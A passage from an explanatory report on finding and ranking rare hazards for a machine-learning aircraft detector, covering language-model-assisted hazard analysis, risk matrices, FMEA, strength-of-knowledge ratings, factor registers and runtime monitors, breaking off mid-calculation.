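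Engineers can also write down the assumptions behind a design, state the opposite of each, and ask when the opposite would be true. The drone's requirement assumes that whatever the model reports as a laser is one, that turning the camera away does little harm, and that attacks are short. Reversing these assumptions leads to the glinting rail, the unseen intruder and the camera that can never be turned back. This method is more direct than the perspective shifts. It would also have revealed the smeared window problem on the aircraft, because the team had assumed that other aircraft drift across the picture.

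However, engineers can only reverse an assumption they have noticed. The perspective shifts may be most useful for noticing assumptions, because an odd statement such as "detecting the laser helps the attacker" makes people look for the assumption it contradicts.

### Hazards by the thousand

All these methods depend on people having enough time and imagination. Language models can suggest possible hazards quickly and cheaply, and researchers have been testing this use since ChatGPT appeared. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), an analyst discussed three versions of a simple system with ChatGPT, and the results suggested it could usefully support hazard analysis. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied ChatGPT to emergency braking in cars and to managing electricity demand. They concluded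 that it may be inadequate without human intervention because it was not reliable enough.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which works backwards from the losses people want to avoid to the conditions and control actions that could cause them. For a chat application that recommends hiking trails, they identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

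The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of these hazards, such as the application recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. But this is a position paper with one worked example, and they did not compare the 50 hazards with an expert's list or check whether any occur in the real application. Some entries have the same problem as the reflecting lens. For instance, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing feature, and someone still has to work out what harm would follow.

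A program can also make a model work systematically. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), the software creates an empty slot for every combination of a controller, one of its actions and a way that action could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, as engineers do with a grid of guide words. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles that the researchers had set for its analyses and all 8 for the machinery around them. A weaker pair recovered 12 and 3 respectively. The results depended on the choice of models, and they measure how well the tool recovers principles from a fixed list, which is different from finding a new hazard.

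### Agreement with experts

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It uses 3,000 cases from car makers' safety projects, in which certified engineers had described and rated hazards. All the cases concern one malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not. Nine language models received the driving situation, including the road, weather, traffic and speeds, along with three solved examples. They had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, and then rate the danger. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the engineers' versions.

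When given only the solved examples, every model scored at least 0.956 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for the causal chain of the hazardous event was 0.200. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models generally do well at generating such events. The models tended to leave out details that affect the danger, such as curves, slippery surfaces and poor visibility. The scoring method may also be partly responsible for the low scores. In one published example, the engineers' version has the car going downhill and the model's has it on a straight road, but the situation as printed does not mention a slope.

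The ratings were also poor. Engineers rate how often a situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well the driver could avoid it, and a fixed table turns these three ratings into a safety level. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.261 on the safety level, a measure that combines missed and wrong assignments for each level and averages over the levels, with 1 as a perfect score. A few simple rules, based on factors such as the difference in speed, reached 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of hazards they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures, a serious error, from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent.

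SAFARI measures agreement with experts and cannot measure whether models discover new scenarios. The models receive the malfunction and the situation, so they don't have to find a scenario. If a model described a real danger that the engineers had missed, its score would fall.

High agreement with an expert can also be misleading. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write hazard worksheets from the diagram of a chemical plant. All four worksheets closely matched an expert's, with F1 scores above 86 per cent, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense as hazards.

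### Scenarios from past incidents

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,964 of these reports to generate new scenarios. The user chooses an outcome, such as the crew taking evasive action. A language model then selects contributing factors from fixed categories, including weather, light and phase of flight, and writes an account of how they led to the outcome.

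The researchers tested three small models in 12 configurations and generated 200 scenarios with each configuration. In the configuration they judged best overall, 13 per cent of the outputs were invalid, for example because they had the wrong outcome. They measured realism by comparing each scenario with 1,993 held-out reports. On average, a scenario and its closest real report had 46 per cent of their combined factors in common. Older algorithms that select factors without a language model did about equally well, so the language model's main contribution was the written account.

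In a second version, one of those algorithms chooses the factors and the language model only writes the account, which eliminated the invalid outputs. The algorithm looks for combinations with a high plausibility score,

π = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₚ,

where p is the number of causes and fₖ is the share of all combinations of k causes that have occurred with the chosen outcome at least once. Suppose low sun, haze and a glider have each contributed to a near miss, and so has every pair of them, but never all three together. The score is then 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, out of a possible 3. If the archive had never linked gliders to a near miss at all, the score would be 2/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 1.

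This helps with the problem of combinations by giving experts a way to choose which of many thousands of triples to discuss first, but it also ranks unfamiliar causes lower. Mascia and colleagues say that by "novel" they mean a plausible combination that nobody has listed, not an unknown way to fail. The archive also under-represents catastrophic accidents, because people report what they noticed and survived. To keep the prompts short, the researchers left out the fields that describe a second aircraft, which a collision-avoidance team would need most.

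### Measuring failures instead of agreement

A more convincing test is to run the scenarios and see whether the system fails. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes such a test on a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. A language model running on a laptop designed the layouts, and a second one criticised them. After each simulation, the first model either varied a layout that had caused trouble or tried a different kind. The researchers ran 512 of these layouts 50 times each, and did the same with layouts from two random generators.

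The robot completed about 80 per cent of the runs on random layouts and fewer on the generated ones. A typical generated layout gave the robot a higher reward than a typical random one, but the worst generated layouts were much worse, which is useful in a search for rare failures. In one of the three worst layouts, with obstacles packed around the starting point, the robot ran out of time in 15 of 50 runs and went to a wrong tile in 7.

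These are real failures of the simulated robot, whether or not an expert would have expected them. But the model could only rearrange tiles and obstacles, so it could not find a factor missing from the simulator. The experiment also did not include an ordinary search algorithm that learns from earlier runs, which the random generators did not do. Such an algorithm might have found just as many failures.

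Novelty can be measured separately. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that use software tools, has a language model label each test case by mechanism, position and type of scenario. A case counts as new if the existing list has no equivalent. A team working on the aircraft detector could combine this check with simulation to find hazards that are both new to the team and dangerous to the model. It would keep only the generated hazards that its experts had not listed, then render them and see whether the detector misses more aircraft. None of the studies described here applied both checks.

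### Who should go first

A team that uses a language model also has to decide when to look at its output. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from a model's list spend most of their time checking its entries, search less widely for what it left out, and doubt their own findings when those are not on the list.

Siddique puts this into a formula. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and the model finds 65 per cent. If the engineer reviews the model's list, the share they find together is

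0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68.

The three factors in brackets stand for narrower thinking, less time for independent search, and self-doubt. The 0.6 stands for managers cutting the schedule because the model is fast. The result is worse than the engineer would get alone. If the engineer finishes a list first and the model then suggests additions, the result is 0.90.

Siddique chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The comparison is also uneven, because the 0.90 assumes that managers do not cut the engineer's time. With the same cut as before, the engineer would find 51 per cent alone, and the total would fall to about 0.67, practically the same as for reviewing the model's list. Having the engineer write a list first is still sensible, because it takes little extra effort and shows which hazards the model added.

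## Rating and ranking the factors

After working through guide words, altered scenarios and a language model's suggestions, a team can easily have several hundred factors but time to investigate only perhaps twenty. Teams usually choose by scoring each factor and sorting the list. The order depends on which scores the engineers give and how they combine them, and some common ways of combining them put rare, severe factors at the bottom.

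### What the engineers score

A current-concern rating records how much a factor worries an engineer now, given what the team knows and the safeguards it has. The rating can change when the team adds a safeguard or learns something new, even if conditions in the sky stay the same.

How much a factor worries the engineers is easy to confuse with three other ratings. Likelihood is how often the factor will make the system fail. Severity is how bad the result would be. Strength of knowledge is how good the data, models and assumptions behind the other ratings are. A low sun may be the most likely cause of a missed aircraft, and a missed aircraft can be fatal. Yet the engineers may worry about it less than they once did, because they have measured the effect and given the pilot a procedure for it. They may worry more about a new coating on the camera window, even though they expect it to do no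 harm, because nobody has flown with it.

Likelihood and severity need precise definitions before anyone scores them. A high sun is certain on a clear July day, but nobody knows how likely it is to make the detector miss an aircraft. If one engineer scored the condition as 5 and another scored the failure as 2, they would seem to disagree, but they might only have rated different things. Below, likelihood means the likelihood of a failure.

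A search for black swans needs to score the severity of each factor's worst credible outcome rather than its typical one. Most aircraft that a detector misses fly past harmlessly, so an engineer who scored the typical outcome would give nearly every factor a 1. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the example of a bus accident, where the expected consequence is a few injuries but many deaths are possible. It suggests entering the ordinary accident and the one with many deaths as separate events.

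The Southampton group's two papers on finding surprises contain no scale for concern. Al-Shareefy and colleagues rank their 104 factors by counting mentions, and their later paper, on altered scenarios, ends with an unranked list. The established schemes, risk matrices and failure mode analysis, do not score concern either, so each team has to set its own scale. The scale below, made up for illustration, ties each score to what the engineer would do.

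| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | I can explain why this will not cause a serious failure |
| 2 | I think we have this under control |
| 3 | Someone should check this before the next release |
| 4 | I want a test or a design change soon |
| 5 | I would not fly the system until we have dealt with this |

Actions leave less room for interpretation than words such as "moderate". The blog essay *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight2Late, 2009) cites a finding by Budescu, Broomell and Po that people can understand verbal descriptions very differently, even with specific guidance on what they mean. It also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75 per cent of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If engineers' scores for the 104 factors followed the same pattern, 78 factors would share two scores and the ranking would hardly separate them.

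### When a low score is a warning

Engineers may rate a factor 1 because they have investigated it or because they have never looked at it closely. The difference matters little if the worst outcome is a nuisance, but if it is a collision, a mistaken 1 is more dangerous than a mistaken 4, because only a 4 leads to a test that exposes the mistake.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives an example from its own industry. Until around 1960, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this, but they used too little gas. Later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open air if the cloud is wide enough. An engineer rating this danger in 1955 would have given it a 1 and could have cited the earlier experiments as evidence.

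Engineers can also score a factor too low by considering only one aircraft. The association describes an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one installation, which becomes about 1 in 100 across a hundred installations. Across a thousand aircraft, it would be nearly 1 in 10. All the aircraft would also carry the same trained network and its weaknesses.

A factor with high severity but low concern is therefore worth re-examining. One example is the smeared camera window, which the team dismissed because it assumed that other aircraft drift across the picture. But many severe factors deserve their low scores, such as a meteorite destroying the camera, which nobody needs to test for. To tell the two kinds apart, the team rates the strength of the knowledge behind each low score.

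### Counting mentions

The Southampton group ranks factors without scoring them, using only the count of mentions from the last of the eight steps. The pilot's decision-making process came first, with 11 mentions. Al-Shareefy and colleagues take the most mentioned factors to be the most influential and the least mentioned to be possible sources of surprise.

The count depends heavily on how the engineer words the analysis. Each step builds on earlier answers, so factors introduced early are often repeated and counted again. In step 5 the researchers named the pilot's decision-making as what the system must influence, and in step 6 they repeated the same words to describe the purpose of the system's control actions. Writing "this purpose" in step 6 instead would have lowered the pilot's score without changing the analysis. The position of the sun relative to the camera appears in the conclusion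 of step 7, the last step before the count, so there was much less opportunity to repeat it.

Inconsistent names can also distort the count. The conclusion of step 7 tags the camera once as "own aircraft camera" and once as "own camera". Unless someone merges the two tags, the camera counts as two factors, with its mentions split between them.

The rule is also hard to prove wrong. A factor with many mentions is considered important and a factor with few may be a surprise, so the count will seem to have predicted an accident caused by either kind. Only the factors in the middle get no attention, and there is no reason to think they are safer.

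Factors that appear only once in the count are still useful, because nobody has thought them through and an engineer could spend a few minutes on each. Counting how many engineers independently name a factor would remove the effect of one person's phrasing, but it would also put a danger that only one engineer knows about at the bottom of the list.

### Five factors and four engineers

An invented example shows how much the ranking rule can change the order of the factors. Four engineers rate five factors for the aircraft detector from 1 to 5. Each engineer scores concern without seeing the others' scores, and then the group agrees on the remaining scores. For strength of knowledge, 1 is weak and 5 is strong.

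| Factor | Concern, by engineer | Median concern | Likelihood | Severity | Strength of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds reported as aircraft | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Low sun close to the intruder | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| High summer sun | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Circling gliders | 2, 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Smeared window | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Birds worry the engineers most because false alarms have interrupted every recent test flight, although a false alarm is rarely dangerous. The training images don't show high summer sun, so the engineers can only guess at its effect. The software may merge two circling gliders into one track, but the pilot would still get a warning about that track, so the engineers give the gliders a severity of 4 instead of 5. They can rate the smeared window only by relying on the assumption about drifting aircraft,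 which nobody has checked.

The engineers rank the factors in three ways. The first ranking sorts them by median concern, and the second by likelihood times severity. The third includes only factors with a severity of 4 or 5 and puts those backed by the weakest knowledge first.

| Place | Median concern | Likelihood × severity | Severe, weakest knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birds (5) | Low sun (20) | Smeared window (1) |
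| 2 | Low sun (4) | High summer sun (12) | High summer sun (2) |
| 3 | High summer sun (3) | Birds (10) | Circling gliders (3) |
| 4 | Circling gliders (2) | Circling gliders (8) | Low sun (4) |
| 5 | Smeared window (1) | Smeared window (5) | Birds (not severe enough) |

If the team had time for only one investigation, it would choose birds, the low sun or the smeared window, depending on the sorting rule. Sorting by concern favours whatever has recently caused trouble. The third order favours the factors the team has examined least. This is closer to the aim of a Black Swan analysis, but the top-ranked factor may still be harmless.

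The median hides a disagreement about the gliders. The fourth engineer, who flies gliders at weekends, gave them a 5, but the median is 2, just as it would be if all four had given a 2. The average, 2.5, doesn't help much because it leaves the gliders in fourth place. If the team prints the lowest and highest scores beside the median, everyone can see the 5 and ask the engineer about it. How much weight a lone expert deserves depends on how well experts judge rare events.

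### Risk matrices and the trouble with multiplying

The middle column of the ranking is a simple form of risk matrix. A risk matrix has levels of likelihood along one side and severity along the other, with a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Many organisations number the levels and multiply likelihood by severity.

Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so a severity of 5 is worse than a 4, but by an unspecified amount. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, points to an example matrix in the British aviation regulator's guidance on safety management. The matrix's numbers imply that a remote event with hazardous consequences is twice as risky as an improbable event with major ones, but that ratio comes from the numbering, not from any measurement.

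The ranking of the five factors depends on how the severity levels are numbered. Suppose the engineers decide that each step up in severity means roughly three times as much harm, and number the five levels 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Multiplying by likelihood now gives 400 for the low sun, 100 for the smeared window, 90 for the high summer sun, 60 for the gliders and 15 for the birds. The engineers have not changed their judgement of any factor, but the smeared window rises from last place to second, and the birds fall from third to last.

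The best-known critique of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent). They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe events tend to be rarer, following a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

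Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the example behind that last result. The matrix has only two levels, low and high, on each side. A hazard that is low on both gets a low rating, and a hazard that is high on one side only gets a medium rating. The true risk is frequency times severity, and the two are linked by

frequency = z − severity.

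Suppose z, the sum of a hazard's frequency and severity, is 0.75, and both scales are divided at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 then has a frequency of 0.65 and a risk of 0.065. It is rated medium because its frequency is high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, more than twice as much, but it is rated low because both values are low. Risks in the low cell lie between 0.125 and 0.141, while those in the medium cells never exceed 0.125. Using the matrix to decide which of two such hazards is worse therefore always gives the wrong answer, whereas a random choice would be right half the time.

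This matters for Black Swan analysis because candidate black swans are severe and mostly rare, while a detector's everyday problems are mostly mild. Vatanpour et al. expect the same pattern in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, since good risk management makes severe events rarer.

They also looked for the reversal in data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can pass on in Canada. Severity and frequency had the required negative correlation (−0.81). Range compression was easy to find, since the risks rated low ran from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But every infection rated medium was a larger risk than every infection rated low. The reversal appeared only when the researchers added four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem is genuine but of limited practical scope in these data, and that matrices should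 "inform, but not drive" decisions.

Their figures also show that multiplying severity by frequency can hide the difference between a rare, severe risk and a more common, mild one, even when both are real quantities. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, so its risk is 0.1. Hepatitis G, with a severity of 10 and a frequency of one in a hundred, has the same risk. A blood service might reasonably treat the two as equal for some purposes, but a team looking for black swans would want to tell them apart.

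The risk practitioner Julian Talbot agrees with Cox that matrices need caution and careful explanation, but objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor one and that the article lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would help engineers agree on where a hazard belongs, but they would not fix the two-level example, where the order is wrong even though every value is exact. Matrices are also quick and easy to use, according to the international standard on risk assessment cited by Vatanpour and colleagues, although the standard warns that ratings vary a good deal between people.

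People still recommend matrices despite such warnings. A review described in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found 68 oil-industry papers since 2000 that promoted them as best practice and showed a matrix in use. The reviewers removed repeated examples and examined the remaining 30. The known flaws they list include range compression and that scores tend to cluster in the middle of the scale.

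A more radical response is to stop using matrices. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems with them and proposes fully quantitative methods instead. For the smeared window, a first estimate might assume that half of all flights have a smear. The smear covers a thousandth of the picture. If aircraft on a collision course are equally likely to appear anywhere in the picture, the share that the smear hides, at least until they grow larger than it, is about

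0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. The half is a guess, and the even spread is doubtful because much of the traffic will appear near the horizon, but both assumptions are now in plain view and someone can challenge them. The result also suggests that the team may have been right to worry little about the smear, though for the wrong reason. Estimates like this are harder for the summer sun, because nobody can calculate how a network will respond to light it has never seen.

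### Severity, occurrence and detection

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, which the National Academies list among the basic tools of safety-critical design, adds a third score. Analysts go through the parts of a product or the steps of a process, list the ways in which each can fail, and score every failure for severity, occurrence and detection. Occurrence corresponds to likelihood. Detection is high when the existing checks are unlikely to catch the failure. The product of the three,

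RPN = severity × occurrence × detection,

is the risk priority number, and analysts deal with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the four engineers add detection scores to the invented example, again from 1 to 5.

| Factor | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High summer sun | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| Low sun | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Circling gliders | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Smeared window | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
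| Birds | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The summer sun now ranks first, because a test set of only January images cannot reveal a failure in July. The birds rank last because everyone notices a false alarm. The detection score is therefore useful for a learned component, since it rises where the test data have gaps. But the smeared window still ranks near the bottom because its occurrence score of 1 depends on the unchecked assumption about drifting aircraft. Adding a third ordinal score also doesn't make multiplying them any safer.

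Engineers from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland adapted FMEA to machine learning in 2025. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides model development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. For each step, a template lists possible failures, causes and good practices. Teams using the template assign the three scores themselves and multiply them as in ordinary FMEA, so the arithmetic problem remains.

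The template ranks weaknesses in the development process, while a Black Swan analysis mostly ranks conditions in the world. The two sometimes overlap. For example, one failure in the template is a data request that arrives late or takes too long, so that the model learns from outdated data after the season has changed. An engineer who read that line might well notice that every simulated image shows the sky on 1 January. The paper also mentions dirt on a sensor's lens, but as something that distorts the collected data. The engineer would have to think of dirt on the lens during flight, and of circling gliders, without help from the paper.

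The template is still untested as a ranking method. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work, so nobody knows whether the steps with the highest numbers cause the most serious failures. The template seems most useful as a second table beside the factor list, for finding which part of the development process let a factor through.

### Scoring the knowledge behind a score

Aven's approach to risk adds a judgement about how far the other scores can be trusted, rather than trying to repair the multiplication. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association illustrates the idea with two coins. Most people would give an ordinary coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, and they would probably give the same figure for an unseen coin that might be abnormal. The probabilities are equal, but people have symmetry and long experience to support the first and almost no evidence for the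 second.

To judge the strength of knowledge, the association suggests asking how reliable the assumptions are, how good the data and models are, whether the experts agree, how well they understand the phenomena, and whether anyone has thoroughly reviewed the whole basis for that knowledge. For the smeared window, asking how reliable the assumptions are is enough to expose the problem, provided somebody asks about the drifting aircraft. Knowledge about the low sun is much stronger, because the team has images with glare and has measured how many aircraft the detector misses in them.

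The association then changes the usual rule, under which a risk is acceptable if its estimated probability is below a fixed limit. In the new version, whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the knowledge behind the estimate.

| Estimated probability | Strong knowledge | Medium knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the limit | Accept | Accept | Give the estimate little weight |
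| Moderately or just below the limit | Accept | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |
| Above the limit | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |

The smeared window belongs in the top right cell, as do most dangers that a team has dismissed too quickly. This is the only cell without a clear instruction. The association warns against relying on the probability there but does not say whether to accept the risk. A cautious team could treat the cell as an instruction to gather evidence. For the smear, that might take an afternoon, using a dirty window and some recorded flights.

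Strength of knowledge is itself a judgement, and people can get it wrong in the same way as the rating it is meant to check. The engineers who trusted the early experiments with natural gas would probably have scored their knowledge as strong. To discover the mistake, they would have had to ask whether the experiments used enough gas, and it is hard to question a result that everyone accepts. The score works best on assumptions that nobody has tested, like the one about the smear.

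A team could investigate the top two factors from each ranking instead of settling on one ranking. In the invented example, median concern contributes the birds and the low sun, likelihood times severity adds the summer sun, and weak knowledge adds the smeared window. The risk priority numbers add nothing. The circling gliders come third or fourth in every ranking, so they would be the only factor nobody investigates, although the one engineer who flies gliders gave them a 5. The team would have caught this by checking whether the experts agreed. If it treated their disagreement about the gliders as a sign of weak knowledge and lowered the gliders' knowledge score from 3 to 1, the gliders would move up to second in the weak-knowledge ranking, behind the smeared window.

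## Recording flagged factors and acting on them

The factor register records each score, the reasons for it, what the team decided to do, and what would make the team reconsider. A score is hard to use once people have forgotten why they gave it. For example, the 5 for the circling gliders means little to a reader who doesn't know that it came from a glider pilot.

### A complete entry

The layout and entry below are illustrative. The entry covers a low sun behind an intruding aircraft, and the scores come from the earlier example with four engineers.

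| Field | What the team records | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The condition, precisely enough for someone to recreate it | The sun is within 10 degrees of the intruder, as seen from the camera, during the hours in the ODD |
| Mechanism | How the condition defeats the model, and what else it weakens | Overexposure swallows the intruder's outline, so the network draws no rectangle. The pilot looks into the same glare |
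| Raised by | A person and an occasion | The second engineer, after an evening test flight |
| Ratings and reasons | Every score, with the evidence for it | Concern 4, 4, 4, 3; likelihood 4; severity 5; strength of knowledge 4. In 40 recorded encounters with glare, the detector missed 16 intruders |
| Dissent | Who disagrees, and why | The fourth engineer gave a 3 because pilots already learn to search near the sun. The second replied that glare hides aircraft from pilots too |
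| Assumptions | What has to be true for the ratings to hold | The pilot follows the search procedure. The 40 encounters resemble those in service |
| Action | What the team will do, and by when | Add glare images by June; warn the pilot when the sun is in view; cost a radar |
| Owner | One person who reports on the action | The lead perception engineer |
| Reopens when | An event that someone will notice | A new camera, window or network; an ODD that extends closer to sunset; a report of a missed aircraft near the sun |

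How a factor causes the failure determines what the team can fix. If the sun saturates the pixels around the intruder, the image doesn't contain the intruder's outline, and no training can recover it. If a faint outline survives but the network fails to detect it, training on more examples may help. An engineer can often tell which has happened by examining the raw images.

Sun glare, like the smeared window, is more dangerous on a collision course. The intruder's bearing stays constant and the sun barely moves in a minute, so an intruder that starts in the glare stays in it.

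Writing each assumption separately makes it easier for reviewers to challenge. An entry for the smeared window would give the claim that aircraft drift across the picture its own line, and any pilot reading the register could object to it. The event that reopens an entry needs to be just as specific, such as the delivery of a new camera, which somebody will notice. An instruction to "review when necessary" could leave an entry closed for years.

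Many entries begin as suspicions. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses the term "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that the condition can set off the system's response. A new window coating that nobody has flown with is still a potential triggering condition. The low sun no longer is, because of the 16 missed intruders.

### More data or a narrower domain

The most obvious response is to ask for more images with glare. A worked example comes from Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal version of a method from the University of York called AMLAS. Their example is a car's detector for stop signs. They list six features that could affect it, each with a few levels, including four for glare angle: none, 0, 30 and 60. The detector has to reach a mean average precision of 0.90 across all these levels.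 (Mean average precision combines missed objects, false alarms and how well the rectangles fit.) The dataset also has to include every viable combination of levels. There are

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations before anyone removes the impossible ones.

These angles are too coarse for the aircraft detector, because the danger in the entry lies between 0 and 10 degrees. The team could ask for encounters at 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, with a separate pass mark at each angle so that good results at 30 degrees cannot offset bad ones at 0. Paterson and colleagues also want developers to keep a separate verification set away from the people who build the model. That set should over-represent realistic hard cases, and its collectors should think like adversaries, for example by looking for a small glider in haze beside the sun.

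Engineers still have to turn a requirement about the sky into one about images. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work on a system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, they suggest translating weather, for example, into ranges of contrast and brightness. For the low sun, the equivalent might be the share of saturated pixels around the intruder, which a program can compute for every image.

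Cappi and colleagues restricted the ODD to approaches with only one candidate runway, because an object detector would have trouble choosing the correct runway from a parallel pair. They insist that this restriction be negotiated with the system's designers, since it changes where the aircraft can use the system.

A higher minimum sun angle can greatly reduce operating time. At 40 degrees north, the sun is roughly 10 degrees above the horizon when the hours in EASA's example ODD begin and end. Raising the minimum to 20 degrees would shorten the usable part of the shortest day from about seven hours to just over four.

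A narrower restriction would exclude only the patch of sky around the sun. Ordinary software can calculate its position from the time and the aircraft's location and attitude, and can show the pilot which sector the detector does not cover. This avoids losing flying hours but leaves the pilot without help in the direction where it is hardest to see. Either restriction makes the team's claim about the detector more accurate. Only the first restriction keeps the system out of use when the sun is low, and it does not remove the risk that an intruder is there.

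### What runtime monitors detect and miss

A runtime monitor checks a perception model during operation and triggers a response if it classifies the output as unsafe. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many designs. The main families of monitor differ in what they check.

| What the monitor checks | What it can detect | Main weakness |
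|---|---|---|
| The input image | Sensor defects, unusual light and weather | Simple versions miss new kinds of object and subtle changes in familiar ones |
| Activity inside the network | Images that the network processes unlike its training data | Results vary with the layer and dataset, and there are no settled guidelines |
| The network's confidence | Unfamiliar, degraded or deliberately altered images | It does less well at finding the model's actual errors |
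| Consistency over time | Objects that flicker in and out | Someone has to define or learn what counts as consistent |
| Agreement with another sensor | Missed objects and wrong positions | It helps little with pure classification |

A consistency check could catch the aircraft whose bounding box keeps disappearing, but not one that the network never detects, because an undetected aircraft has no track to interrupt.

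Many monitors flag out-of-distribution inputs, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that an image's familiarity does not determine whether it is safe. Such a monitor would probably have missed the clear skies that caused problems for the detectors of Smyers and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues prefer to judge monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions. In an earlier study by Ferreira and others, several monitoring methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

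False alarms are also a problem. Researchers often report the share of bad inputs that a monitor catches when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of good ones. At one image per second, rejecting the other 5 per cent would mean 180 false alarms an hour. The software could wait for several rejections in a row before acting, but there is little time to wait when two aircraft are closing head-on at 130 metres per second.

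Detecting the low sun does not require a learned monitor, because the sun's position is predictable and a few lines of code can count saturated pixels. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a simple filter of this kind for the stop-sign detector. The filter rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and a rejection can put the whole vehicle into a safe state.

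An aircraft has no safe state that it can reach quickly. It cannot stop in the air, and a pilot who takes over when the camera is dazzled is probably dazzled too. A car can sometimes brake or hand over to its driver, although Ferreira and colleagues point out that braking may be unsafe on a motorway and a handover may be hazardous when there is little time to react.

Changing course would help because the intruder would no longer stay at a constant bearing. Suppose two aircraft are 2 kilometres apart and approaching head-on at 65 metres per second each. Once one has turned by 30 degrees, the intruder moves 10 degrees away from the sun in about seven seconds, while the aircraft are still about 1,200 metres apart. But a pilot flying west in the evening cannot turn every time the sun comes into view, so this fallback suits occasional checks better than continuous protection.

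A monitor can still be useful after the flight. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that logs its verdicts and links each one to a safety goal. The owner of the low-sun entry could use such a log to learn how often the condition occurs, rather than relying on 40 encounters.

### A second sensor and independent layers

A second sensor can detect what the camera misses, and may do so even when nobody knows why the camera missed it. In *Chasing the Black Swan* (2023), Malcolm Jones of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment applies the same idea to flaws in nuclear warheads that nobody has discovered or knows where to look for. He thinks the best practical protection is several independent layers of defence, because an accident usually requires a sequence of failures and one working layer can stop it.

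Jones illustrates such a sequence with the plot of an old film. A bird disables one engine of an airliner, and the jolt spills the captain's coffee onto an unsealed equipment box. The coffee leaks into the circuits, and the other engine fails. The captain then tries to land on a beach and hits a pier that a contractor should have demolished the week before. No team would list that scenario in a register, but sealing the box would have stopped the sequence even if nobody had foreseen the coffee spill.

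The layers have to fail for different reasons. To achieve this, Jones ranks fundamentally different concepts highest, followed by different applications of one concept, different engineering of it, and different materials. Two cameras with separately trained networks rank fairly low because both depend on visible light. Pairing a camera with a radar ranks higher. Jones also warns that one abnormal environment can affect every layer at once.

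A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 2 per cent of intruders appear in glare. A camera misses 40 per cent of those, as in the register entry, and 0.2 per cent of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

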